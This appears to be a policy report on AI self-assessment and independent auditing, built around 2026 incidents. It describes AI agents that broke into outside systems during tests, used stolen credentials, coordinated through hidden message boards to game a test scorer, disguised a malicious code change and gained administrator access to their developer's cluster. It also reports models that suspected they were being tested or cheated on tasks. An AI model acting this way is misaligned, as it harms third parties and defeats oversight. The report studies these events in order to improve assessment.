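METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It agreed with the overall conclusion but noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its tests for unwanted behaviour, had missed. METR also worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better. Having another organisation run the tests would not by itself solve that problem.

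An outside tester can also share its client's assumptions. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic realised that their tests were connected to the internet, and the earliest of the resulting incidents dates to April, about three months before anyone noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also reported an incident from its own tests in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. These cases weaken any claim that outsiders are simply better at testing, but they fit a more modest argument for using several testers with different setups and having someone check those setups.

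### Harm to other people

A developer's logs record what an agent did, but they contain much less about what happened to the people it affected. In one of the incidents with Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

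Anthropic could reconstruct these steps from its transcripts, but not how many hours the security company would spend replacing credentials or whether any of that company's customers were affected. It had to ask the organisations its models had broken into, and by 30 July it had reached only two of the three.

Complaints from victims could fill this gap, but a victim first has to know that an agent was involved and whose it was. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. A shop or government office that receives a damaging request from one of the other agents may blame a human visitor, and the developer's assessment will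 then never include the case.

Responsibility can also be split among several companies, as it was in the PocketOS case. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agents that businesses build on its platform, and those businesses can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Each could assess its own part carefully and still miss a harm that arises from the combination.

### Comparing one company with another

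Self-assessments are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests, thresholds and wording. One developer's "low" risk may be another's "moderate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve providers' frameworks and found that only three committed to publishing their risk assessments on an ongoing basis. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a separate reporting standard, STREAM, to compare item by item what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported about tests for chemical and biological misuse. These reports were among the most detailed available.

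Outside assessment does not automatically make companies easier to compare. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies it studied. The Future of Life Institute does rank companies, but its reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so a small difference in grades means little. Comparisons need shared tests and a shared format, whoever does the testing. The lack of comparable results is a problem mainly for customers and regulators who have to choose between companies, and is not evidence that any single assessment is wrong.

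### The case for self-assessment

Companies have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. They know their systems best and have data and computing power that outsiders lack. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let some agents reason at far greater length than its customers can, so an outsider testing the public product could not have reproduced those conditions. Anthropic identified all three of the incidents with Irregular by the day after it began searching its test records. No outside body could have started that quickly without already having access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accordingly describes a process carried out by internal teams, with outsiders complementing them where appropriate.

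Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. Full transcripts of a break-in could reveal a victim's weaknesses or teach others how to repeat the attack. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations and promised to release one with light redactions. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for outside audits, accept that many details are rightly confidential.

Companies can also point to what they have published. Both Anthropic and OpenAI described failures that embarrassed them, including some that the victims had never noticed. Besides working with METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's proactive review and quick disclosure were encouraging, but he was concerned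 that its tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

Outsiders with access have also sometimes endorsed a company's conclusions. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team evidence that did not appear in its draft risk report. Both teams questioned some of the report's arguments but agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk. Anthropic changed parts of its training as a result. METR also agreed with the main conclusion about Opus 4.6.

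Companies do have the knowledge and data to assess their own agents, but the events of 2026 showed that they do not always read their records promptly. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but searched them only after a competitor had disclosed an incident. OpenAI held the logs but did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The need for secrecy justifies keeping some material from the public, but not from every outsider. Companies already show confidential information, under strict contracts, to financial auditors and to firms they hire to attack their systems. Companies deserve credit for voluntary disclosure, but it shows readers only the failures that a company found and chose to publish.

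### Dishonest, incomplete or impossible to verify?

The record of 2026 does not suggest that companies are generally dishonest. A company trying to hide its failures would be unlikely to have raised its own past risk rating, as Anthropic did, or to have told organisations about break-ins they had not detected. Zhu found that companies are less likely to announce when they weaken measures, which could reflect concealment or ordinary enthusiasm for new measures.

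Anthropic's explanation of its July incidents shows how an honest account can still lean in the company's favour. On 30 July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test setup more than the model's conduct. It also listed several ways they differed from OpenAI's incidents. Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same post that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs of one test that its target was real, but carried on each time. Claude Mythos 5 had at first reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

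In a fuller and more critical assessment in September, Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the models' behaviour: they tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. The company had published many of the relevant facts in July, so a careful reader could already have doubted its first interpretation. This is a reason to publish detailed facts alongside a verdict.

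The evidence that self-assessments are incomplete is much stronger, and a good deal of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic overlooked a whole set of platforms and later revised its account of its models' behaviour. OpenAI has conceded that early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. All assessments miss something, not only self-assessments, but these omissions came to light through a competitor's disclosure, an outside tip or a later internal review, and a company can't count on any of those happening in time.

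Ordinary outsiders also can't verify most published self-assessments, but this is because of how companies share information, which could change. METR disputed parts of Anthropic's work once it had access. Until such access is common, few people can discover a false claim, so the lack of proven dishonesty is only weak evidence of honesty. For the July incidents, Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the members of Congress have asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

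## What did the outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show?

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a test of how much outsiders can learn about an incident when a company gives them access. OpenAI shared some of its records with three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and why. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August.

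### The terms

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July. The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there over three visits, the last on 15 and 16 August.

OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

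- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether they took active steps to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI had asked for the last of these. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

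OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they state that it had not. They do note some substantial cuts. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty word for word, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

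The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### What the agents did

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the improvised message board the agents had used, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

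The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and asked for help. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but 53 of them posted 1,188 messages within three hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

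Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

Some agents risked ending their own runs to do experiments whose results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have, but they are unsure how much the cooperation helped overall, since it also caused conflicts and distractions.

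A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Giving agents an obvious way to reach a person would be an easy precaution, but the transcripts give little reason to think it would have been enough.

### What the report corrected

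Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They already knew how to generate the flag for any task, having worked it out within hours of finding one another, about two days before the break-in. OpenAI had instead reported in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, and news coverage repeated this, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

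As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Platformer's columnist had repeated the earlier explanation since the attack and corrected it in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* after reading the new findings.

The older account was partly right. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts as they joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Asked for one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell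 apart.

The correction still matters for test designers, because restricting access to the answers might stop an agent that is only seeking them, but it does nothing to stop an agent that already has them from trying to make it look as if it got them legitimately.

### Events outside the period

The behaviour began before the period covered by the investigators' evidence. OpenAI staff had said at the Black Hat security conference that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, in which an agent finds a board that others had already set up. For the rest of the period from 26 June to 6 July, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps had taken place.

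The behaviour continued after 13 July. Platformer quotes OpenAI's admission that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters over the following six days. This access is arguably more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that controls its developer's computers might interfere with the systems meant to monitor it. METR and Redwood Research could not examine this later episode.

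The report therefore contains much about what the agents did after they found the board, but little about why they were so ready to use one. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this because training was outside the investigation's scope.

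The investigators could examine the test, however, and they concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own analysis supports this. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. Impossible tasks were very probably part of the cause. But OpenAI had added a question about the test and left out training, so the report could easily make readers think the test mattered more than training.

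### Gaps in the data

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the activity these covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15, but found only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six, and its larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

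OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, this time using a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. They repeated their check with 100 new messages, found the exact action behind 93 and identified a likely author for six more. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

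This check is one of the most useful parts of the investigation. An outsider usually can't know what a company has held back, but a random sample from one source can reveal gaps in another. It worked here because OpenAI had handed over the whole message board and provided more data in response to the result. The investigators had been willing to publish using the smaller set of data, with a clear warning.

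The investigators' evidence was incomplete. The copy of the board did not cover the agents' communication elsewhere, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some transcripts were also unreliable as evidence of what the agents had done. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that something external shut the agents down but do not know what.

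### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents on the board. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only parts of it.

The investigators caught several errors in the model's work. For example, it left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had the model review the case again, it suggested that the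 first analysis might have been too harsh.

The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model might have reduced this conflict of interest, although it could have made just as many mistakes. The investigators do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed using one. They argue convincingly that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

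Wijk and colleagues warn that the model's bias may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent and their teamwork more impressive than they were. The bias is fairly unlikely to have affected the counts of agents and messages. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans is less reliable, because it depends on the model's judgement and is the kind of reassuring result that such a bias would produce.

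### What METR had asked for

In late July, METR had called for more ambitious investigations. It wanted companies to record incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, an investigation of the most serious ones. These investigations would look for root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. The table compares the access that METR wanted, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators received.

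| What METR asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, as training was out of scope |
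| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

Not having the main model seriously limited the investigation. Transcripts show what happened under one set of conditions. With access to the model, the investigators could have changed those conditions one at a time, for instance by giving it a solvable task or removing the message board, to see whether it still tried to break into other systems. They could also have tested whether it would do something worse, another question METR had wanted to ask but the agreement excluded.

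METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and had suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation, and it did well by that standard. It established the scale of the agents' cooperation and corrected the public account of their motive within about six weeks of the attack. But it was not a root-cause investigation, and OpenAI cannot cite it as outside confirmation that its repairs will work.

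### Was it independent?

Some critics deny that the investigation was independent. They point out that OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, supplied the data and could cut text from the report, and that METR depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next incident. In their view, OpenAI got good publicity for allowing outside scrutiny but submitted to little of it. One critic argued that the investigators should have demanded the earlier records once they saw that the agents were already cooperating by 26 June, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Other readers were glad to have the report despite its limits, because they would otherwise have had only OpenAI's account.

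Wijk and colleagues disclose many of these pressures. For example, they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. But they stand by their substantive claims, and they believe that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a good precedent.

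The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control over what the investigators could study, but it is harder to argue that it dictated what they found. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's earlier explanation of the attack, showed that its first sets of transcripts were badly incomplete, and published a long list of reasons to doubt their own work. OpenAI was not obliged to let them in, a point Platformer makes about its disclosures generally, so if they had withdrawn, its mistaken account of the motive might have stood. OpenAI acknowledges that their assessment informed its own analysis, so where the two reports agree, their agreement is not entirely independent confirmation.

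Cotra went much further in a personal essay published a few days later, writing in a passage quoted by Platformer that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI ...". The joint report contains no such estimate. This may be because Cotra was free to speculate under her own name, while the report had to answer seven narrow questions from the evidence and satisfy three authors, though a suspicious reader might suspect that OpenAI's feedback softened it. The report's drafts would show how much OpenAI's comments changed, and publishing the drafts next time would let readers check.

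## What does an independent and transparent assessment require?

METR and Redwood Research could correct OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and a company with more to hide might have refused. An assessor is independent if it can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without relying on the company's goodwill. An assessment is transparent if others can see how the assessor reached its conclusion. A government laboratory that tests models in secret may be independent, but its assessments aren't transparent. A company's tests of its own models aren't independent, even if it makes them transparent by publishing all the logs.

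### Who has power over the assessor

AI developers usually choose their own assessors, so they can pick one who is lenient or who lacks the skills to find the worst problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that this arrangement has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they recommend standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a favorable assessor.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck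 a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. This rule removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, an audit firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are few frontier developers.

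Insurers, regulators or business customers could pay instead. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), would bring in the founding members and the first capital. The fund would keep assessors from depending on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry if the FMF's members decided who received the money.

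A company can also get a true but flattering result by asking auditors a narrow question. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. Time and money will always limit what auditors can examine, but the audit report can list what they left out and why.

In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, assessors need its written approval before publishing their research, and confidential information includes their findings and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are reasonable purposes, but the excerpts do not limit refusals to those grounds. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a weaker right. The company could correct errors and supply further evidence at fixed points, the auditor would record the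 company's objections, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining dispute.

A company's power to end its relationship with an assessor is easy to overlook because the company may never need to use it. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn without public notice, and any assessor who annoys a developer may lose access to its next model. US financial regulation partly addresses this problem for auditors. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, who then states publicly whether the company's account is correct. An AI assessor could at least insist on the right to announce when an assessment starts and when it stops.

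Assessors may also have conflicts of interest, since many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to declare theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, with exceptions because the field is small.

### Financial auditors and crash investigators

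Financial auditing shows what can happen when the assessed company pays its assessor. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing substantial income if it upset its client. It also sometimes checked work it had helped design.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit, and it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can discipline them. The audited company still pays the auditor, and PCAOB inspectors have kept finding careless, box-ticking audits. In Germany, the payments company Wirecard passed years of audits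 before it collapsed in 2020.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without a company's permission. Federal law lets its staff enter a crash site and inspect related records and facilities, and the board can subpoena witnesses and evidence. Congress funds the board and the president appoints its members, so it is independent of the industry but not entirely independent of politics.

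The NTSB still relies on companies for expertise, usually from engineers supplied by the airline and the manufacturer. These engineers work under the NTSB's direction and may not release information about the investigation without its consent. In June 2024, for example, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to its findings on a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, because Boeing had discussed unpublished details with journalists. OpenAI's contracts, by contrast, let OpenAI decide what the assessor may release.

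The NTSB can recommend changes but can't fine anyone or order repairs. Its reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear its conclusions.

Auditing suits routine checks on many companies before anything goes wrong. Legal powers matter most after a serious incident, when the company has the strongest reasons to limit an inquiry. An AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board would need a law granting it such powers. It would also need companies to preserve their records, because an AI company may delete a customer's logs after 30 days, whereas an airliner carries a crash-proof recorder.

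### What a frontier AI audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes auditing the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how its staff make decisions. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Many of its authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or would benefit from demand for them, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

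Their main argument for this breadth is that an auditor can be right about one component and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
- The company changes the system after the test, for instance by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
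- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help to carry it out when software splits the work into many steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not.

The proposal covers developers but not companies that only deploy other people's models. It would not have covered the access tokens at Railway, for example, which were a major factor in the PocketOS case. Brundage and colleagues expect separate assessments to cover particular uses.

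The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusion. An audit at a higher level may still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Intentional concealment; differences between documents and practice |
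| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the main systems' internals; samples of logs and training data; past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
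| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They call these dates uncertain and their cost figures very uncertain.

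The levels combine depth with breadth, but a real assessment can be deep and still narrow. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read far more transcripts than an AAL-1 audit would normally involve, but they could examine only about two weeks of activity and not OpenAI's governance, so a single grade would describe their work poorly.

Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. The company's certificate would lapse or go under review when a condition it depended on no longer held.

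### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. It could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access and checking whether that team reaches the same conclusion. Several governments could appoint members of the body's board, so that no single government or industry controlled it.

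The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations founded in December 2025, has written a first standard, AEF-1. The standard bars payment that depends on an assessment's results and requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they assess.

Agreed methods for testing agents are less developed, and auditors do not yet have an agreed standard for agent safety to check companies against. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives outside evaluators detailed advice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It covers automated tests of language models but leaves out tests of agents, of safeguards, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For agents, it refers readers to guidance by NIST, METR and others.

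### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions for third-party assessment:

- In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning.
- In *robustness* assessment, they apply methods of their own or attack the safeguards as a criminal might.
- In *supplementation*, they lend the developer expertise that it lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

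For the release of its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. It changed its process in response to their recommendations and gave reasons for the ones it rejected.

Supplementation can improve a developer's tests, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust the results, since the experts are helping with a self-assessment. Confirmation and robustness assessment can support a claim of independent scrutiny if the assessors have enough freedom.

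The FMF and Brundage and colleagues agree that assessors need expertise, independent judgement and good security, but disagree about who should be in charge. In the FMF's account, developers bring in assessors at times and depths that suit the model and its risks. The FMF says assessors should receive only "the minimum information necessary", and names training data and model weights as things to protect. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to take part and to give assessors enough access to satisfy sceptical outsiders, including access to weights and training data at the higher levels. The FMF's report does not cover broader auditing of companies.

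The difference partly reflects different aims. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need only a second opinion on one test, while a customer or government that doubts the developer's honesty needs an assessor who can examine things the developer would prefer it didn't. "Minimum necessary" is a sensible rule for handling secrets, but it protects the public only if someone other than the developer can decide what is necessary.

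### What each kind of access makes it possible to learn

Brundage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an assessor sends requests to the model and reads its answers. Grey-box access gives a partial view of how the model works, and white-box access includes its weights. They found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access. The table adds other sources an assessor of agents might need.

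| Access to | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The model, with the tools and software that make it an agent | What can the agent do, and how often does it misbehave in situations the assessor sets up? |
| Model internals, and the ability to train the model further | Is the model hiding an ability, or could someone else bring one out? |
| Versions with safeguards on and off | How much harm could the model do if its safeguards failed, and how much do they prevent? |
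| Logs of tests and real use | What has the agent actually done, and did anyone notice? |
| Training data and methods | Did training reward the behaviour, and had the model already seen the test? |
| Staff | Do people follow the written policies, and has anyone overruled a warning? |
| Risk assessments, decision records and incident reports | What did the company know when it released the system? |
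| Records of computing use | Has the company trained or run models that it has not mentioned? |

Reading the logs can change an evaluation's result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after reviewers read the runs and discounted those in which the model had cheated.

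A model's written reasoning can give grounds to doubt a reassuring score. Apollo Research, another evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to believe that doing well on a test might cause its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control cases. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do when it did not suspect a test.

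Assessors also need enough computing power. When the UK AI Security Institute let models process ten times as much text in a hacking exercise, their performance rose by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit tested. An assessor who can only run short tests may wrongly conclude that an agent is incapable of an attack.

Draft EU rules would go beyond the access most assessors now receive. They would specify that access for evaluations can include model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider gives its own employees (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The employee standard is useful because a company can't easily argue that assessors need less access than its own staff have for the same task.

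### What to publish and what to keep back

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish at least the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should also report uncertainty. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

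OpenAI asks for much the same in its playbook, along with details of the tools an agent had, the computing budget and the checks for cheating. These are good recommendations, but OpenAI's contracts still let it decide whether an assessor of an unreleased model may publish such details.

Some material should reach only a few people. ISED suggests sharing sensitive results with governments or other trusted bodies under suitable controls and giving developers the details they need to fix a weakness. For example, a public report might state that testers bypassed a safeguard, while the regulator and the developer receive the method. Evaluators also have to keep some test questions private, even from developers, because a model trained on them would get misleadingly high scores.

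Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. Readers need this confirmation because they can't check what was left out. A useful redaction notice would mark each cut and give the kind of information removed, the reason and who requested the removal. It would also include the auditor's opinion on whether the missing text affects the conclusion.

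Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, but the agency publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant to the accident. The agency, not the airline, chooses those parts. An investigator of AI agents could do the same with the agents' transcripts, removing passwords and personal data but keeping the passages that explain what went wrong.

### Safe harbour for outside testers

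Researchers without a contract can find problems that invited assessors miss, but the tests they need to run may look like abuse. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, so a researcher who tries risks a suspended account or a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow stated conditions.

Brundage and colleagues want the promise not to retaliate to cover both lawsuits and suspended accounts. In return, researchers would have to report their findings responsibly, refrain from copying or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. Developers can publish testing rules and make this promise without waiting for legislation. Some already do part of this. One developer writes in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it permits and encourages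 good-faith attempts to find weaknesses through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws.

A developer's permission to test its agent doesn't cover other people's websites. OpenAI can let a researcher attack its model, but only a website's owner or a change in the law could allow the researcher's agent to break into that website. Testers will therefore often have to build copies of the services an agent might use.

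Paid auditors may also need legal protection. A company could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price, and that risk might deter small audit firms from examining the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues support some protection but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. Careless auditors should therefore still face some liability.

### Cost, secrecy, expertise and false assurance

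Even a basic audit would be expensive for a start-up, take up staff time and might delay a release. For the largest developers, a few hundred thousand dollars is a minor expense, and they can gain from the results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that testing by the US and UK governments led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. The case for AAL-3 and AAL-4 is weaker for now, because nobody has shown that they are practical or what they would cost.

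Security is a harder objection, because every outsider with deep access could leak a model or lose control of it. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute have both lost control of models during tests. OpenAI (2026) explains that the institute had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The institute identified 19 unsanctioned events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one of them it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The institute noticed three days after the tests began and contained the activity within about an hour.

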